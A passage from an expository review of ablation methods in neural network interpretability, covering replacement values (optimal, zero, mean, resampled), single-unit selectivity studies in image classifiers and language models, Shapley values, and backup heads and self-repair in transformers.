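| Intact | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |

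Peak ablation did the least damage in OPT and Mistral, the two models that predict the next word. In the image model, the differences were within the noise. In RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, zero ablation did better than peak ablation once 90% of the neurons were removed, with 11.2% accuracy against 6.4%. Resampling did much worse in most of these tests. Mistral's accuracy fell to between 18% and 27% when half the neurons were removed. However, the researchers took their replacement values from random characters, random tokens or generated text, and values from ordinary text might have done less harm.

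Peak ablation is a total method, so by the proof it cannot beat the optimal constant for the same loss. It can also do badly when a neuron has no single default value. In the example with squares, 1 and 3 are equally common, and choosing either gives a gap of 32, almost twice the gap for the mean.

### Is there one right question?

Li and Janson designed their method to answer how well the network could have done on the task without the component. If that is the question, theirs is the only correct answer among total methods, because a replacement that does worse adds harm that doesn't come from the component's absence.

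The weak point is the phrase "without the component", because an optimal constant is still a value that a researcher has tuned to help the rest of the network with this task. It carries no information about any particular input, but it may carry a good deal about the task. Suppose a part equals 5 on every input and the output is again its square. The optimal, mean and resample gaps are all 0, and the zero gap is 625. "Importance" could mean that a part helps distinguish one input from another, which this part does not, or that the network would fail if the part output 0, which is true here.

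Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If all the inputs are sentences about two people and a gift, the ablated component still carries the information that the sentence is about two people and a gift. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of ablation therefore partly defines the task a circuit has to perform, and that scores for how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model depend on that choice as well as on the circuit.

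The strongest evidence that different replacements measure different things comes from *Beyond Importance*, in which Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared zeroing a component with swapping in its value from a similar prompt. For each intervention, they averaged the squared change in the model's preference for the right answer and divided the average by twice the variance of that preference, to put both interventions on one scale. They subtracted the zeroing score from the swapping score, so a positive difference means that giving the component the wrong content does more harm than removing its content.

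On factual questions, the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ranked ninth out of 24 groups of components under zero ablation and first under the paired measure. In a prompt about who owns Yahoo! Tech, replacing the layer's output with its output from a prompt about a carnival in Cologne moved the right answer from first place to 95th.

Guo and colleagues then varied the donor prompts to find out what the layer was carrying. The swapping score was 0.214 when the donor differed in both subject and relation (such as "is a citizen of"). It fell to 0.081 when the donor had the same relation, but only to 0.172 when it had the same subject, so the layer seems mainly to carry the relation. Attention layer 9 showed the opposite pattern, and its score fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the donor had the same subject.

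The effect that Li and Janson treat as contamination is the measurement here. The harm from a wrong value depends on how it is wrong, and this reveals what the component represents. An optimal constant is designed to suppress that effect, so it could not have distinguished the two layers in this way.

"Best performance" also depends on how performance is measured. If the example with squares uses absolute error instead of squared error as the loss, the mean, resampling and √5 all have a gap of 4, and zero has a gap of 5. Li and Janson acknowledge that they have no fully precise definition of importance and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of it is correct.

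Researchers who want to measure how much a network depends on the information a component carries about the input should replace the component's value with the optimal constant rather than zero, the mean or a resampled value, if computing it is practical. The optimal constant also suits engineers who plan to prune a neuron, because the next layer's biases can absorb any constant. To find out what a component represents, researchers should swap its values between chosen inputs. Zero is the right replacement for testing whether the network can run with the component switched off.

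### How much the choice matters in newer models

Zero and mean ablation often give similar results in models newer than GPT-2. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated sets of heads and MLP layers in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks. The accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they were selected. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a set of school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. This difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

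*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests why. Results from zero and mean ablation had correlations between 0.988 and 0.999 in models from five families, including Llama and Mistral, whose average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero. The linear formulas predict this pattern, since the zero gap exceeds the mean gap by an amount that grows with the square of the mean. Much of the literature on ablation, including Li and Janson's main experiments, uses GPT-2, so the large advantage of the mean over zero may not hold in other models.

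Even when zero and mean ablation give similar results, neither constant is necessarily close to the optimal one, because both could mislead the network to a similar degree. None of these three studies reports results for optimal ablation.

The choice of replacement may matter more when researchers keep a small set of components and ablate everything else, because small errors from so many replacements can compound. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that eight components in a model built like GPT-2 small were still enough to produce a prediction when zeros replaced every other neuron and attention channel at that position. Eight random components were not enough for any of 115 predictions. But *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that when only some heads of two Llama models were kept, results varied more with zeros than with means. It also warns that a good score may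 simply mean that zeroing removed heads that had been interfering.

Mean ablation can also have too small an effect to be informative. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studied attention heads in models trained to reason at length. The paper splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In a pilot on a small reasoning model, the versions of mean ablation that were feasible to run barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study therefore used zero ablation and interpreted a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way.

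Resampling is a stricter test than mean ablation. In work on sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues checked their circuits with mean ablation. A more demanding standard would require that any component outside the circuit could take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting the task. They report that this standard was much harder for their circuits to meet. This is partly because, in the linear formulas, replacing a component's value with a random one gives twice the expected squared error of replacing it with the mean, even without other sources of error.

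The replacement value also affects which search methods seem to work. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that were good at finding important components when the test swapped in values from other inputs did much worse when it used zeros. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that changing only the strength of the added noise changed which components of GPT-2 small its method selected.

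In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of replacement value within one search procedure. On the name task in GPT-2 small, circuits found with counterfactual values deviated from the full model by 0.03, on a scale where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.30 for optimal constants. The differences were much smaller in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16. The comparison favors counterfactual values because the benchmark tests every circuit with them, and the researchers say they expected the matching method to do best. They also used a less compute-intensive version of optimal ablation, with constants trained before the search instead of during it.

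The benchmark includes one model built to contain a known circuit, so scores on that model do not depend on any test ablation. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, means scored 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73. The counterfactual method lost its lead on this model, but a single artificial model can't establish which replacement is best in general.

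## What removing single units has shown

Researchers who have settled on a replacement value still have to decide which parts to ablate. An obvious choice is a neuron, or unit, that responds strongly to one class of input, such as pictures of dogs, because the network seems likely to need it for recognising dogs. The reasoning behind this choice has several steps:

1. The unit responds much more strongly to one class than to the others.
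2. Its activation therefore carries information about whether an input belongs to that class.
3. Later layers use this information to recognise the class.
4. Nothing else in the network could supply the same information.
5. So ablating the unit will make the network worse at recognising that class.

Researchers can check the first premise by recording activations, and the second follows closely enough from it. The third and fourth concern the rest of the network, so recording from the unit cannot establish them. Ablation tests the conclusion directly, but if the predicted damage does not appear, the result does not show which of these two premises was wrong.

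### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured how selective units are with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

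For example, suppose the XOR network classifies inputs as "odd" (exactly one 1) or "even" (zero or two 1s). Unit h₁ averages 1 on both classes, so its selectivity is 0. Unit h₂ averages 0 on odd inputs and 0.5 on even ones, so its selectivity is 1. The table counts an output as correct only if it is exactly right.

| Unit set to 0 | Selectivity | Accuracy on odd inputs | Accuracy on even inputs | Overall accuracy |
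|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| h₂ | 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The perfectly selective unit matters less overall, although all the damage from removing it falls on the class it prefers.

Morcos and colleagues ran the experiment on three much larger networks: a simple network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They set units to zero and measured how much the loss rose on test images. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. On ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others.

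Pooling the layers may have contributed to the negative figure, because selectivity in the CIFAR-10 networks rose with depth while the damage from ablation fell. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, the early layers still showed a negative relationship, but the later ones showed none. The selectivity index also gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class, so they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which does capture that information, and got similar results.

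The same paper examined how much networks depend on single units in general. The researchers shuffled some of the labels in the training data, which a network can fit only by memorising them. They then ablated more and more units in random order and plotted the remaining accuracy. These cumulative ablation curves fell sooner for the memorising networks. The proposed explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be one the network needs.

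Networks trained on correct labels showed a similar difference in how well they withstood ablation. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy, so this measure might help engineers choose settings without a separate test set.

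Networks trained with batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, were more robust to ablation, and their units were less selective. Morcos and colleagues therefore suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units might mislead researchers. This goes further than their ablations can support, because they measured the loss over all classes together, whereas by the argument above, the damage should be to one class.

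### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing single units changed accuracy on each class. They used two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

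These results are compatible with the earlier ones because each class makes up only 1/365 of the test. A 50-point loss on waterfalls lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.14 points, and small gains on other classes can offset even that. In the three AlexNet layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing any one unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Yet for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that a unit's selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but found that it predicts damage to the worst-affected class well.

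Among 365 classes, the worst-affected one will show some damage by chance. To check for this, the researchers ablated random directions in the same layers, which did less damage to the worst-affected classes than ablating units did. They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

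The argument also implies *which* class will suffer, but the evidence for this is weaker. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a unit's worst-affected class from its selectivity for every class. In networks the classifier had not seen, it was right for 38% of units, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most units. One reason may be that Places labels scenes rather than objects. The bed unit, for example, has no class of its own and can matter for any scene in which a bed is a useful clue.

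How a network is trained also affects how much damage removing a single unit does. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing any one of that layer's units did much less damage to the classes it affected most, and far fewer of the units matched a human concept. Removing single units from the preceding layer did more damage to particular classes than it had without dropout.

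In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units from a network small enough to examine one unit at a time. The network had hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and recognised MNIST digits with 94.6% accuracy. The table shows four units from the first hidden layer.

| Unit removed | Loss of overall accuracy | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
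| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 points | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 19 | 11.6 points | 1 suffers much more than the others |
| 6 | 1.4 points | little effect on any digit |

Unit 19 supported the argument best because it seemed to serve a single class, but several units that were harder to interpret mattered more. Four of the 20 units hardly mattered at all, and their incoming weights had barely changed from their random starting values. In 20 further networks, Meyes and colleagues found that removing units whose weights had changed more during training generally did more damage. Engineers can therefore use weight change as a rough way to find removable units without ablating each one.

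The gain on the digit 5 shows a weakness in measuring damage by class. Class accuracy counts only the images that belong to the class, so a network that answered "5" to everything would score 100% on fives. Removing unit 3 may just have made the network answer "5" more often. Likewise, a fall in class accuracy can mean that the network has become less likely to give that answer to any image, even if it can still distinguish the class. Counting how often the network wrongly gives each answer would help to separate these possibilities.

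### Changing selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to any reliance on ablating trained networks. Training adjusts the rest of the network with the unit present, so removing it afterwards can't show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit or whether more selectivity would have helped. Ablation can also make an important property look unimportant, because if several units share the property, removing any one of them may have little effect.

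Their alternative was to control selectivity while the network was learning. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

If α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity; a positive α has the opposite effect. The average includes every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be selective because its units represent the classes.

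Reducing selectivity improved the test accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. At α = −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network, and it got increasingly worse as selectivity dropped below 0.10. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 was just as accurate with selectivity cut by a factor of about 2.5, and lost only about 2 percentage points when selectivity was cut by a factor of about 20.

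Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and by α = 5, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet had fallen to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out the explanation that the extra selectivity had left many units permanently inactive.

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading selectivity over combinations of units instead of losing it. To test this, the researchers searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. They also compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by linear remixing of units. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty had done more than move selectivity from single units to combinations.

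The experiment shows that image classifiers can do without most of their class selectivity if they are trained without it, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. The bed unit can be important to one trained AlexNet even if another network could learn to recognise bedrooms in a different way. Despite its faults, ablation is still the more relevant test for explaining an existing network.

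Morcos and Leavitt later revised the conclusion that selectivity is largely unnecessary. Working with Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, they tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks during training on ImageNet (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

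Strongly penalizing selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training did lasting damage to accuracy, but the same penalty did almost none if it began after the first epoch. The ablation results were consistent with this, since removing selective units from these layers hurt accuracy most early in training. Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units that remain there as vestiges of a stage when the network needed them. They speculate that a network is nearly linear at the start of training, so all its layers learn crude shortcuts to the answer together.

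In the fully trained networks, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random units in the early and middle layers, but more damage in the last group of layers. Selectivity is therefore better evidence that a network needs a unit near the output, where the network has to separate the classes, than in earlier layers. The bed unit was also in its network's last convolutional layer.

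### When a necessary part has another function

Even if a network does need a unit to recognise a class, recognising that class may not be the unit's function. Jonas and Kording's simulated microprocessor is a hard case for this further step. The full results of removing its transistors one at a time were:

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
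| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to label each of the 186 transistors in the second row by the one game that needs it. For example, suppose one transistor matters only when an addition carries a 1 into a certain column, and only Donkey Kong performs such an addition while starting up. Of the three games, only Donkey Kong would need the transistor, but the transistor's function would be to help carry the 1.

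The details of the test make the label even less appropriate. Jonas and Kording "removed" a transistor by forcing its input high, which kept it switched on. Keeping it off might have broken different games. They counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw the first frame, so the test shows only whether each game can start with a given transistor stuck on. Jonas and Kording also think the findings are unlikely to carry over to other games.

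The bed unit could also be misnamed after the class most affected by its removal. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell most on youth hostels, but "youth hostel unit" would be a poor name because the unit responds to beds. If Places had no youth hostel category, a different class would have been affected most, and the unit would still have responded to beds.

Removing a larger part can give a better clue to its function. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist studying a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The machines whose only fault is in their video output all have damaged video cards, so the neuropsychologist concludes that the card is necessary for video. This is also a fair description of what the card is for, but it does not explain how the card works. Jonas and Kording similarly accept that removing a whole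 graphics chip might show roughly where a function is located, though they wouldn't call that understanding.

Neuroscientists disagreed about what the chip experiment showed. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison with the brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains have a lot of redundancy, and a chip can run any program, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". Evolution shaped the brain over millions of years, while a small team designed the chip. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory was more sympathetic and thought the paper had put into words what most thoughtful people already believed, that current methods might never explain how the brain computes.

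Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It is smaller and deterministic, it has one kind of transistor, and researchers can observe and alter every part. Jonas also told Science News that such experiments on the brain are not useless, and that the difficulty is getting from their results to an explanation.

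Sejnowski's point about software also applies to an image classifier. Its weights hold the whole program, and training shaped them for one fixed set of classes, so a unit devoted to waterfalls is more plausible than a transistor devoted to Donkey Kong. The point about redundancy is a weaker defense of the method. Redundancy doesn't make the results of single removals easier to interpret, and it can also make an important part seem to do nothing.

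### Single neurons in language models

A language model is more like the chip in that the same weights handle many tasks, depending on the prompt. Selectivity has been a good guide to what some of its neurons do, but a poor guide for others.

The clearest success comes from a transformer trained on a much narrower task, solving Sudoku puzzles. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) identified final-layer neurons tied to particular cells that can hold only one digit. The test used 1,000 boards with two such cells, so the second cell served as a control. Ablating the neuron or neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill lowered the probability of that move by 0.59, while the raw score for the other cell's digit rose slightly. The model therefore needs these neurons in the one situation they respond to, and removing them does not impair its handling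 of a very similar one.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found a similar pattern for words with two meanings, though it removed neurons in groups. In GPT-2, ablating neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 0.55 on sentences that used that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences that used the other. Ablating the same number of neurons that did not distinguish the senses had little effect on either kind of sentence.

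Results for whole languages are less clear. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models and ablated the top fraction for each language. The ideal result is a double dissociation, in which ablating each language's neurons harms that language significantly more than the other. Only five models showed one, although all 17 showed some effect in the expected direction when the paper combined the two comparisons. The neurons that fired most strongly for a language were often not the ones whose removal would affect the model most. In those cases, the third premise seems to fail, because the model makes little use of the information the strongly firing neurons carry.

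Model size can change the result too. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined "Agent" neurons, which respond to whoever performs the action in a sentence. Ablating them lowered performance by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium. In the study's own models, the effect reversed as size increased. In those models, the researchers zeroed the neurons' weights and then trained the model further on the task, which tests whether a model needs the neurons to *learn* the role. The GPT-2 tests involved no retraining and measured whether the model needs the neurons to use what it has already learned. Leavitt and Morcos had drawn much the same distinction for image classifiers.

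A neuron can also look dispensable because of how researchers measure the damage from removing it. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examined BERT, an older language model with 9,216 neurons. For each of six AI models, it selected between 53 and 92 neurons that helped distinguish that model's text from human writing. Replacing these neurons with their averages reduced accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 points for five of the six models. But the study measured the accuracy of a probe reading all 9,216 neurons, so the result shows that many others carry the same information, not which neurons BERT itself relies on.

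Some neurons are necessary without being selective for anything in particular. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) ranked neurons in 21 models by how much adding noise to the input changed their activations, then zeroed them in order, starting with those that changed most. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave "Paris" a probability of 74% as the capital of France after losing one neuron, 46% after losing two, and 0.0005% after losing three.

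"Capital of France neurons" would be a bad name for these three, because Qin and colleagues found that removing such small sets ruined the models' predictions on ordinary text of every kind. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors similarly stopped all three games. A test with only questions about capitals could not have revealed this broader damage to the models. To claim that a neuron serves one class, researchers therefore have to check that removing it does not impair the others, as the Sudoku study did.

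The most direct recent evidence about single neurons in a large general-purpose model comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They measured damage to Llama-3.1-8B by KL divergence, which is zero when a change leaves the model's predictions unchanged. After "an", one set of six neurons makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel. The divergence was 0.06 with all six present, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed.

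One of these six neurons could perform most of the group's function alone. When it was the only one of the six left intact, the divergence was 0.68. A researcher who ablated only this neuron would have concluded that it did almost nothing because, by the fourth premise, the other five could supply what it normally supplied.

In a different set of neurons, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Single neurons in the same model can therefore be almost irrelevant or almost indispensable to a behaviour they take part in. Shilov and colleagues ran the tests on "an" after zeroing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the relevant layers. If they tested the copying neuron in the same way, removing it might have less effect in the intact model, where neurons outside the set could partly replace it.

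## Removing several parts at once: redundancy, compensation and circuits

Removing parts one at a time can miss what they do together, as with the six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B favour vowels after "an". In the simplest case, two duplicate neurons are each enough to produce some behaviour. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other is still there. Removing both destroys the behaviour, so a researcher who ablated only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither neuron matters.

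### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in the 1950s, divides a group's result among its members. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the neurons in the set S are working and the researcher has ablated the rest. With n neurons in total, the Shapley value of neuron i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum covers every set S of the other neurons, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. Equivalently, if every neuron starts ablated and they are restored one at a time in random order, a neuron's Shapley value is the average gain in performance from restoring it.

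For the duplicates, let V be 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If A returns first, V rises from 0 to 1. If B is already back, A adds nothing. Each order is equally likely, so

φ_A = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

and B gets ½ as well. As *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) explains, the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The values must add up to the group's total, a unit that never adds anything must get zero, interchangeable units must get equal values, and the values for a sum of two performance measures must be the sums of the separate values. For two duplicates, the total is 1 and the neurons are interchangeable, which is already enough to fix the answer at ½ each.

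Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring the network's performance with every possible set of neurons, and the number of sets doubles with each added neuron. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) therefore estimated the values by sampling. They removed the filters of an image classifier in random order, setting each to its average output, and recorded how much performance fell at each step. They stopped each run once the network had effectively stopped working, and focused later samples on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. Each of these two shortcuts cut the computation roughly tenfold.

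In Inception-v3, a classifier with 17,216 filters, a few filters had large Shapley values and most had values close to zero. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. For a single class, such as "zebra", removing filters chosen by their Shapley values for that class reduced performance on it more than removing filters chosen by their individual ablation effects. One would expect this if some of the important filters partly duplicate one another.

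Ghorbani and Zou also used negative values to find filters that made a network worse. One network that classified faces by gender was right for only 54.7% of Black women in a test set designed to reveal disparities between groups. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised this to 81.9% and only slightly reduced accuracy on the data the network was built for. Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 cut the success rate of images altered to fool it from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew which filters were missing could still design new images that fooled the network.

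### What an average leaves out

A Shapley value gives redundant neurons some credit, but you can't tell from it that they are redundant. The table compares the duplicates with two other arrangements. In one, A produces the behaviour and B stays idle unless A fails. In the other, A and B each supply half of what the behaviour needs.

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley values of A and B |
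|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| A active, B a backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| A and B both necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ |

Single ablations distinguish the last row from the others. No set of ablations scored only by the final behaviour can distinguish the first two rows, because V is the same in both for every set of working neurons. Philosophers call the middle case preemption, where one cause acts and so keeps another from acting. A alone causes the behaviour on an ordinary run, yet B gets half the credit. To discover that B contributes nothing on that run, a researcher has to look at what B does while A is working.

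Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Ghorbani and Zou mention a case in which a network performs well when two neurons, A and B, are both present or both absent, and poorly when only one is present. Suppose performance is 1 in the first two situations and 0 otherwise. Adding A then lowers performance by 1 when B is absent and raises it by 1 when B is present. The average effect is zero for both neurons, although removing either one from the intact network lowers performance from 1 to 0. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) describes the Shapley value as the mean of a distribution of effects, one for each combination of other paths that a researcher might replace. Reporting the spread along with the mean would reveal this kind of cancellation.

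Published criticism of Shapley values mostly concerns input features, such as the pixels of an image or the fields of a loan application. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game being scored does not suit the purposes people use the values for. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives functions in which a feature irrelevant to a prediction has a nonzero value while a relevant one has a value of zero. It counts a feature as relevant if the feature belongs to some minimal set that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, and warns that they could direct people to "the wrong causes of predictions".

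These proofs do not automatically apply to neurons, because a researcher can actually switch each neuron off and measure V. Neuron Shapley is well suited to choosing which filters to prune or repair, where the goal is to predict the effect on performance, but much less suited to explaining which neurons caused a particular answer.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has something close to the backup arrangement. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences with a name. For example, a sentence might introduce Mary and John and then say that John gave something away, so that the correct last word is "Mary". They measured the model's raw score, or logit, for "Mary" minus its logit for "John", which averaged 3.56. Three attention heads near the end of the model, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to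 the output.

The researchers removed all three name movers at once, replacing them with their average values on sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then labelled the eight heads that now had the strongest direct effect on the output "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of these already behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, one preferred the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The backups are therefore a mix of near-duplicates and heads that normally do something else.

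Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training was the cause. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about a named player's sport, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its values with those from other prompts.

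The method compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with every other layer held at its normal output. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers are allowed to change. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since the ablation might also disrupt later layers. In one case, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than it had in the intact model.

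When attention layers in the middle of the network were ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect predicted 92% of the variance in this compensation. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, although it could still have encouraged it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network and so rewards robustness.

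### Compensation or artefact?

Researchers now call this kind of response self-repair. To measure it for single heads, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, used

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit after an ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 and its ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They resampled the heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

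Three different processes can produce a positive number in this formula, and only one of them is a part taking over another's job.

The simplest is normalisation. Before a transformer reads out its answer, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. With all other parts frozen,

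Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the ablated head had been adding 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The formula for self-repair gives 0.29, more than half of the head's 0.5 contribution, although no head or neuron has responded to the ablation.

The replacement value affects how often the stream shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the stream shrank in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head that had been helping could even raise the correct logit. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the self-repair, which are different quantities. They treat the figure as a rough indication.

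Another process is reduced erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. The head's direct effect is x, but its net effect is only 0.3x. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron has nothing to subtract, and the formula counts the missing 0.7x subtraction as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested. Different neurons did so on different prompts.

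McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference between erasure and true backup with a toy model, y = x + f, in which x normally equals the input u. In the erasure version, f is always −x, so y is always 0. In the backup version, f is 0 while x is intact and u when x is removed, so y is always u. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both versions, but x contributed to the output only in the backup version. They saw both patterns in Chinchilla. In deeper layers, less of the response came from attention layers and more from erasing MLPs. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of the response came from MLPs, so little of it resembled one part standing in for another.

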